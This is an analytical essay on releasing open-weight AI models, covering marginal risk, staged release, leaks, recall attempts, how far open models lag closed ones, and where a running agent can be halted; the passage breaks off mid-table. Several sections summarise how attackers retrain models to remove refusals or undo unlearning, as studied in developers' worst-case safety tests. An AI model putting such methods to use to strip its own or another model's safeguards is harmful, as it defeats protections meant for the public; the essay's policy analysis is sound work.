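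Developers now justify releases by comparing a model's risk with that of existing models. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions to comply with harmful requests to see what an attacker could get from them. None of these tests showed a material increase in risk over existing open models, so the company published. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model that is no more capable than its rivals may still be easier to use or adapt for harm. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing and outside audits for a release that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below them.

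There are three objections to relying on marginal risk, and I find the first two hard to answer.

If regulators judge each release only by the risk it adds to what is already available, small increases can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they allow any release that raises total risk by no more than 5%. Fifteen successive releases could each pass and together more than double the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how it might happen in practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. One more such model adds little, but the best models on that test were within five points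 of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the group as a whole had advanced considerably. Regulators could instead measure each release against the risk at a fixed date, but then the fifteenth developer could fairly complain that holding back its model would achieve almost nothing.

Using closed models as the baseline causes a different problem, because a provider can later withdraw or repair a closed model. If it does, an open model that added no risk at release starts to add some, and nobody can withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues rightly say that analysts should not assume closed models are safe, since users get around their safeguards too. That is a reason to examine those safeguards, but it doesn't make a temporary risk equal to a permanent one.

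Irreversibility also makes a wrong assessment more expensive. Suppose a developer misjudges a model that goes on to cause $10 million of harm a month. If the model is available only through a hosted service, and the host notices the harm and stops it after two months, the damage is $20 million. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues. Defenders of open release can reply that the release is to blame only for the harm done before somebody else would have published a comparable model. If that would have taken a year, the mistake costs $120 million, six times as much as on the hosted service. At a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is $1.2 million with published weights and $200,000 with the hosted service. Whether that difference is too much depends on what people gain from the release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for those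 benefits and cannot deal with risks nobody has thought of.

Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That seems slightly too strong, because the absence is some evidence about the safety of the models people have had, though not much about that of more capable ones.

### Scrutiny, privacy and continuity

Outsiders can study a hosted model mostly by sending it questions, but with the weights they can also examine its internal workings. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discoveries that researchers can remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. When a provider retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

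Attackers can use the same discoveries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Access to weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them, and some questions can't be answered without the training data as well. A developer could get part of the benefit by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, but it would then be choosing who scrutinizes its model.

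Open weights are easier to defend for private use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the hospital can also keep the same version as long as it likes, while a hosted model can change without notice. The drawbacks are that criminals get the same privacy and that the hardware for the largest models is expensive.

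Users don't always need their own hardware to keep using an open model, however, because if one company stops hosting it, another can take over. A Mozilla opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which open models grew from 1–2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. A closed provider can promise to keep a retired model's files, as Anthropic does, but customers still depend on its decision to offer the model again. For ordinary models, continued access may be the best argument for openness, and Amodei himself calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

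### When to block a release

Buytaert would allow publication by default. He would let a government block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time, and only on clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. "Would releasing this model make catastrophic harm much easier?" The comparison is with closed models and other tools people can already get.
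2. "Would blocking its release meaningfully reduce that danger?" A restriction that merely moves access to another country or channel does not count.

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable harm to whole systems, which excludes ordinary fraud, abuse and product failure. He would apply the test to closed models too, where blocking a release means stopping the provider from offering access. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed the threshold, but he expected that one eventually would.

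The US government took a similar position in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, according to its summary. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for now but to monitor the risks. It also advised keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later, though that option covers only models that nobody has published yet.

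According to Granier, the Biden administration issued an export rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. By July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models, which helped prompt the industry letter. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

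His proposal would fill a gap in Buytaert's test, which requires clear evidence but doesn't specify who must produce it. If governments have to wait for evidence from use, they will get it after the weights are public. Buytaert does give developers a duty to test, so the two positions are closer than they seem in the public quarrel.

It is harder to answer yes to the second question. Any one country can truthfully say that blocking a model achieves little if a rival abroad will publish an equally capable one, but if every country reasons this way, none will block anything. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread by a few months at most. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also opposes trying to stop the spread, but complains that many defenders of open models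 end the argument there and leave the danger unsolved. She would use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Buytaert does not say whether such a delay would count as meaningfully reducing the danger, and for the first truly dangerous open model, the answer could determine whether to block it.

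## The case for releasing models in stages

Advocates of staged release treat publication as a series of decisions, and would let the developer take each step only if the evidence from the previous one allows it. Supporters of hosting and of open weights both tend to argue about publication as a single decision.

OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months. It began with less powerful versions and watched for problems before releasing the full one. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term has since become vaguer. For models that companies host without releasing the weights, it now means little more than starting with a small group of users. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would begin earlier, by publishing research papers and the model's general design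 before anyone can use it.

### Two schemes of tiers

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. They describe four outcomes. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but clearly offered scientific benefits, credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get health data from the UK Biobank on condition that they protect it. Researchers could also work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights. If none of these options was safe, the developer would not release the model, even if that left most of the world without it.

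Nobody has yet written the tests that would sort models into these tiers. Özcan and colleagues ask government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Their example of a good method is the safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. They do not settle who would approve a particular release, a decision developers now make alone.

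Toh and Jain are more specific. Their scheme scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of four axes, and the highest score sets its tier:

T = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

The capability axis includes the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The autonomy axis ranges from answering prompts to acquiring resources without supervision, and the domain axis covers uses such as biological design or running a power grid. For the last axis, the developer states the system's purpose and provides evidence of how safe it is, including whether its safeguards survive hostile retraining. The highest score on any axis determines the tier, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by describing it as a teaching aid.

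| | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk models | Open weights | Tier 1, for learning: open weights |
| Middle | Downloads for verified researchers, or a sandbox | Tier 2, for research and development: open or gated, with checks that tighten as capability rises |
| Highest-risk models | No release | Tier 3, for frontier systems: recorded access for vetted organisations, never a public download |
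| Who decides | Safety institutes lead on standards, which developers apply | An independent body assigns the tier |

The schemes differ most over how far staged release can go. Özcan and colleagues think better tracing or watermarking could eventually make it safer to release more capable models. Toh and Jain rule out publishing frontier weights at all. They describe Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier" but do not say whether a model should drop to Tier 2 when stronger ones overtake it. It would be just as useful to an attacker as before, so the case for moving it down would have to rest on better defences.

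Autonomy is also hard to score when a model's weights are public. Someone who downloads a model that only answers questions can turn it into an agent by connecting it to the right tools. An assessor would have to score the most autonomous system that people could plausibly build with the model.

### One model, five steps

Suppose a developer has trained a coding model that is also good at finding security flaws, and hopes to publish it eventually.

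At first, only the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can retrain it, return to an earlier saved version or abandon it, and almost everything about the release is still reversible unless somebody steals the weights. Before giving outsiders access, while the model is still easy to change, the developer should find out what it can do without its safety training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before publishing that model: whether an attacker could retrain it to reach the level of danger OpenAI calls High, and whether it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

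Next, a few dozen security teams get access through the developer's servers. The developer can cut them off within minutes, but they will still know about any flaws the model has revealed. Thinking Machines proposes a similar path for its own models and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare defences. To justify the next step, the developer would want to see that software makers had patched most of the flaws found and that testers hired to try to misuse the model had failed.

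The third step is a hosted service for the public. The developer still has all of a host's controls, though it can't retrieve answers already given, including any that a rival has collected to train its own model. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers to learn what retraining adds. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using fine-tuning access to rehearse an open-weight release will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. This makes the rehearsal both more informative and more dangerous than an ordinary hosted service. The developer would have good evidence for going on after several months in which monitoring worked, serious misuse was rare, and no customer's version was more dangerous than the internal tests had predicted.

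A real hosted stage can be much shorter. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company made the model available through its apps and API and would publish the weights by 4 November 2026. The model launched on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Twelve days is little time to notice misuse. A hosted stage with a fixed end date only delays the release of the weights unless the developer is prepared to miss that date.

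At the fourth step, vetted researchers receive the model's files. The developer can demand that they delete the files and sue anyone who refuses, but it can no longer switch the model off. Casper and colleagues examine ways to share a model without giving up all of it, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's servers or encrypting the weights. Neither is ready for large models. Attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of what a large model has. Before publishing the weights, the developer would want these researchers to have tried hard and failed to make the model more dangerous, using the money and skill a real attacker might have.

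The developer cannot undo the last step, publishing the weights. The evidence for taking that step therefore has to hold for as long as people keep copies, including against retraining methods that nobody has invented yet.

Thinking Machines admits it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or what should halt one. But it says the steps need not end in open weights, and that a model held back today may become safer to publish as defences improve.

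### When a vetted copy leaks

A leak by a recipient can turn the fourth step into full release. The testers and customers in the second and third steps never have the files, so they can't leak them. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With five recipients it is about 5%. A developer that could not accept the model becoming public should not give the weights to 50 recipients at that level of risk.

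Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, but argue that restricting access makes frontier models harder to get and uncontrolled copies less common. That is a fair defence of tiers in general, but a weaker one for a model that a single group could use to cause a disaster. For such a model, the sandbox that Özcan and colleagues suggest looks better than a download, since the files stay with the developer. The sandbox could even let researchers examine the model's internal workings on the developer's machines, though they would lose some independence because the developer could watch or end their experiments.

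### What tests before release can miss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented attempt to measure what later fine-tuning could add to a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and, separately, to complete hacking exercises.

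The biology training worked better than the hacking training. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and browsing. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High. The retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model. In hacking, extra training added little, and neither the retrained model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

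Wallace and colleagues note that a real attacker might do better, because their own training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR still objected that OpenAI had not published the thresholds for High, so outsiders could not check how close the model had come. The review also did not cover anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. If a biology start-up heavily retrained the model for honest reasons and published the result, others could build on that work, and OpenAI's tests would not have covered it.

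Few developers have done even this much testing. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release, though Thinking Machines has since done so for Inkling. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation criteria, and most met none.

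Better tests would still not fully establish that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. The hosted stage can't establish it either, because an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can avoid the monitored service and wait. If little misuse appears in the first few months, the model may be hard to misuse, or the people most likely to misuse it may be waiting for the weights.

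Tse and colleagues respond by adding a safety margin. They would set lower warning levels for open weights than for hosted models, so a test score low enough to permit hosting might still rule out publication. This is sensible, but somebody has to set the margin with little evidence about how much later retraining can change a model. Toh and Jain would avoid the problem for frontier models by never publishing their weights, which gives up the benefits of open weights at that level.

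### If a rival publishes anyway

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They propose a shared standard, preferably one that safety institutes in different countries agree on. Until there is one, one developer's caution protects the public only to the extent that its rivals lag behind or are cautious too.

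Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what open models can do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Attackers could therefore already get a better tool for this purpose elsewhere, but Moonshot's restraint kept the best open score at 85.7% instead of 90.5%. That benefit is small, and it would disappear as soon as a less careful developer published a model as good as the uncut version. Restraint by a developer well ahead of every rival would achieve more, because attackers would have no equal model to use instead.

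An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should back safety reviews with a ban on models that fail them. It answers the objection that criminals would download such models anyway by arguing that people say the same about guns, and that gun bans have still made the public safer. The comparison is imperfect because smuggling a gun is harder than copying a file. A ban would work best before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies, and it would do little to stop developers in countries without one.

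## Whether published weights can be recalled, made safe or delayed

When a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer or a government can try to recall the copies. If that fails, everyone else has to rely on safeguards the developer built into the weights or on defences people prepared before release, both of which have a better record than recall.

### How copies spread

Most downloads start at a hub such as Hugging Face. One user's copy there of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* totals 1.6 terabytes, which a gigabit internet connection could download in under four hours. Another account has a copy of the earlier *Kimi K2.5* (2026). If Moonshot deleted its own pages, these copies would stay up until the users or the hub removed them.

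Derivatives are harder to find than exact copies because each has new weights and often a new name. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that a model often passes through several developers in different countries before reaching a user.

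Researchers can trace some of a model's derivatives. They have built statistical tests that show whether two models share an ancestor, and have reconstructed family trees from the weights alone. A developer can also plant a watermark in the weights, though it is difficult to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. A hub that wanted to remove a model could use these methods to find its derivatives. They don't help with a copy on somebody's own machine, because an investigator needs the file to test it.

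### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another. Meta sent copyright notices to sites such as GitHub, but there was no central server to shut down. Within another week, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta published the next generation openly that July.

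Microsoft had even less legal power over WizardLM-2. Its researchers published the model in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the files, so people who had already downloaded them reposted them, and hosting companies kept offering the model. Others had little reason to cooperate with the withdrawal, because Microsoft had missed a required test rather than found a danger.

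More recent attempts to withdraw models have also left copies available. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. Users had saved copies, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. Later that year Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from its AI Studio website after a US senator complained that the model had generated a false criminal allegation about her. Visitors could no longer use Gemma on the site, but anyone could still download the weights.

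A leak to a small group might be easier to contain. Barnett thinks authorities could sometimes intervene before the files spread further, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

Even users who want to comply may be slow. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were building on Chinese open-weight models and that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which are the kind of companies a government could reach most easily. The chairs were arguing for restrictions and had a reason to stress the difficulty, but a company that has retrained a model on its own records would have to find every product that uses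 it, and retrain and test a replacement.

Licences, too, mainly constrain companies like these. Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but it will do little to deter a criminal.

### What hosts and hardware can still limit

Few people who can download a large model can run it for the public. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing weights therefore does not by itself spread the capability on a large scale. Serving many users takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres, and costs more than most people or organisations can afford. Governments can act on whoever controls those chips.

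Running Llama 3.1 405B in the compact format mentioned earlier takes roughly $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Kimi K3's files are about four times as large, so one working copy would need up to $800,000 worth of similar hardware, and a popular service needs many copies. Fireworks, a hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to SemiAnalysis. If a government ordered the main hosts to drop a model, most of its users would quickly lose convenient access.

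A small group needs much less. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor, 32 processors cost about $100 an hour, and the group would not need them for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per release.

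To prevent that kind of use, a cloud company would have to recognise one customer among thousands, even though a rented machine running a dangerous model looks much like one running a harmless model. Identity checks would help investigators afterwards and might deter some people. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use cloud services instead, so that more of the hardware stays where somebody can monitor it.

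The hardware barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. These small models are new, so nobody has to compress the original to run on a cheaper machine. If the first open model with some ability appears four months after the closed one, and one that runs on home computers appears within twelve, the need for expensive hardware delays private use by at most eight months.

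Export controls can slow the training of new models, though apparently not reliably. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Kryś and colleagues still expect control of chips to matter, because new training methods change where the chips can be located but do not reduce the number a developer needs.

### Running a model without a host

Hosts would matter less if volunteers could run a large model together on a peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate without a central server. If one machine drops out, the others reorganise and carry on. Kryś and colleagues warn that inference on such a network might have no obvious point at which to intervene, which people who build these systems call the "no off-switch" problem.

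Much of the progress so far has been in training. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion weights using processors on different continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. As of 2025, no training network was fully decentralised, though several groups were working towards one.

Running a model this way has a different bottleneck, because if each machine holds a slice of the model, every token must pass through all the slices in turn. If there are 20 machines and each takes a twentieth of a second to compute its part and pass the result on, the network produces one token a second, and an agent needs almost three hours to write 10,000 tokens. That would be too slow for a chat service, but a patient attacker could tolerate it, especially since the network could work on many problems at once.

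Volunteers might supply plenty of hardware. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's home computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, although Kryś and colleagues caution that AI work makes different demands on machines. Police could still pursue the people who run the network or distribute its software, as they have with illegal file sharing, but that takes much longer than sending an order to a host.

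### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. But the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Casper and colleagues found that retraining could undo the best methods of both kinds within dozens of adjustments to the weights.

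Some researchers have designed defences to withstand retraining, and they often report that these hold up against thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best ones fail after a few hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Developers can instead keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. When they tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities and used less than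 1% as much computing as training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

This is the most encouraging result for open weights, but the models were small. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering. Casper and O'Brien worked on both this study and the review by Casper and colleagues, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not an independent check. The review also notes that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much this slows attackers down.

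Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a textbook passage or scientific paper containing the answer, the model could use it. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b fits this pattern, because the model did better when it could browse the web, and Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI's filtering of its training data as ineffective. With open weights, the user decides which tools and documents the model gets.

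A model without background knowledge may search badly, just as a layperson finds less in a medical library than a doctor does. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If this is true, filtering would make misuse harder even when the model has internet access.

The two results are hard to compare because developers seldom say how much data they removed or how thoroughly they searched for it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes most of a scientific field, and works poorly for narrow topics and for tendencies such as using toxic language. They leave open how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

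### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept ordinary coding tasks.

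Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The filtering cut the score on this test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%.

So the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points without the filtering, which removed 9.5 of them, or a sixth. The rest of the rise apparently came from learning to write and understand code in general. A developer could probably remove much more of it only by making the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

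How much the reduction matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who will accept any of 100 targets would break into about 81 instead of 90. One who needs a particular target would fail about twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. These figures assume that real targets resemble the test. They also apply only to the model as Moonshot published it, and an attacker could try to add the missing material back.

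With-and-without comparisons of this kind are rare, and Maier rightly suggests that other developers publish them. This one used Moonshot's own test, and it concerns hacking, which draws on a skill that developers want their models to have. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is more specialised, so filtering may reduce the danger more in that area, with less loss of useful abilities.

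Moonshot said that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It argued that this lets abilities spread gradually and helps defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless, and on this view much of the protection comes from the delay.

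### How far open models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the delay by counting the days from the date a model's weights became public back to the release of the first closed model with an equal or better score. He uses scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the following month, so by 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days.

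Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and has a separate index for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs hacking tests, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

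| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days on 4 November 2026; 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, general ability, Amazon Ergo (best US open model) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
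| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis, private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers could train on public questions or similar ones. The longer lag figures therefore deserve more weight than headline comparisons usually give them. For a decision about a dangerous model, the lag in the dangerous skill also matters more than the lag in general ability, and the table shows a longer lag for hacking.

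Short-term comparisons can mislead in either direction. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index at its launch in October, when the best closed model scored 58. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. The gap widened in those six weeks because the closed models improved.

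Raschka adds that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. If a laboratory finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tells people who can prepare for it, they get more warning than the published lag implies.

Even if their lag stays steady, open models keep getting more dangerous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Kimi K3 and found it outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 was still well behind leading American models, according to The Decoder. AISI nonetheless warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

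### How the lag limits a stop

Suppose criminals start using a hosted model to plan attacks. The provider notices after one month and shuts the service down, and the criminals have no equally good tool until an open model catches up. If the attacks would otherwise have continued at a steady rate until defences ended them, the share of the harm that the stop averts is

(lag − time to notice) ÷ time until defences end the harm

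as long as the open model arrives before the defences do. If it arrives later, the stop averts everything after the first month. The table uses invented durations for the harm.

| Lag of open models | Defences end the harm after 6 months | Defences end the harm after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17% | 4% |
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 7 months | 83% | 25% |
| 10 months | 83% | 38% |

In the earlier example with invented numbers, hosting was worthwhile only if a stop averted at least 55% of the harm. With the lags measured in 2026, a stop would avert that much mainly where defenders can act within months. Software makers can often fix a flaw that quickly, at least for customers who install updates. Defences against a new virus may take years, in which case a lag of four months averts only about an eighth of the harm.

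If an open model is four months behind, a provider that takes four months to notice the misuse prevents nothing by stopping, while one that notices within a week prevents almost four months' worth. Good monitoring therefore matters more when open models are close behind.

The lag hardly matters for unintended faults. When OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, few of the people it might have hurt would have looked for an open model with the same fault. Withdrawing a model can end nearly all the harm from such a fault, however good the open models are. The calculation applies to people who misuse a model deliberately and would switch to another.

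It also treats all months as equally valuable, which may underrate the early ones. A few months without a capable tool could give software makers time to patch the worst flaws in their products, or DNA synthesis firms time to tighten their screening. Where the possible loss is mass death, preventing an eighth of it would justify large sacrifices.

Moonshot's principle of staying behind public closed models would preserve some delay if every open developer followed it. But if a provider withdrew a closed model because it had proved dangerous, an open developer could still publish a model that matched it, on the grounds that the ability had already been public for three months.

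### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a closed model's weights eliminates the lag. If the thief keeps the copy secret, the provider may not know that it will still be running after the provider shuts down its service. Smaller files would be easier to steal, and Barnett cites research on how heavy compression could help thieves.

Developers can imitate a stronger model without breaking into its owner's systems. In distillation, they collect the model's answers and train their own model on them. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came mainly from its own innovations in the model's design.

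The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, considers K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is reasonable evidence against complete dependence. However, K3 may still have benefited from distillation, and any benefit would have carried over to K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training.

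The dispute matters for delay because providers can act against distillation, for example by suspending accounts that are used to ask suspiciously systematic questions. These measures should lengthen the lag if open developers rely heavily on copied answers, but will change little if the developers mostly make progress by themselves. K3.1 Pro's short lag suggests that the stronger defences had not held Moonshot back much by October 2026, though nobody knows how far it would have got without them.

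### Government rules on the next release

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

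The exemption is a practical concession, because China could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro. A licensing rule could still delay or block its successor, depending on whether officials treat the simplified procedure as a formality, a real safety check or something in between.

Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a complete halt to Chinese releases would do. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, while the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If nobody could get Chinese weights of that quality, open models would have been about six months behind instead of three. Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days earlier, so the difference would probably have been larger in November.

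## How a running AI system is interrupted or taken over

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop it by refusing to answer requests. Stopping an agent takes more steps, because the model is only one part of it. When an agent sends an email, the model writes an instruction to send it, and an ordinary program carries out the instruction from an account it can log into. Perez points out that this division helps people intervene, because they can revoke the program's login, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes.

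### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where people could halt an agent. The furniture wholesaler's booking agent shows how they differ. Suppose a clerk notices the wrong dates while the agent is on its fortieth order. The program has just submitted a deposit, and the mail service is holding ten emails to customers, scheduled for noon.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What carries on |
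|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The model writes no new instructions for this agent | The program can still carry out instructions it already has, so the deposit goes through |
| The interfaces to tools | Wholesaler | The agent can't log in at the haulier or use the payment card | The program may retry, try another haulier or book by email |
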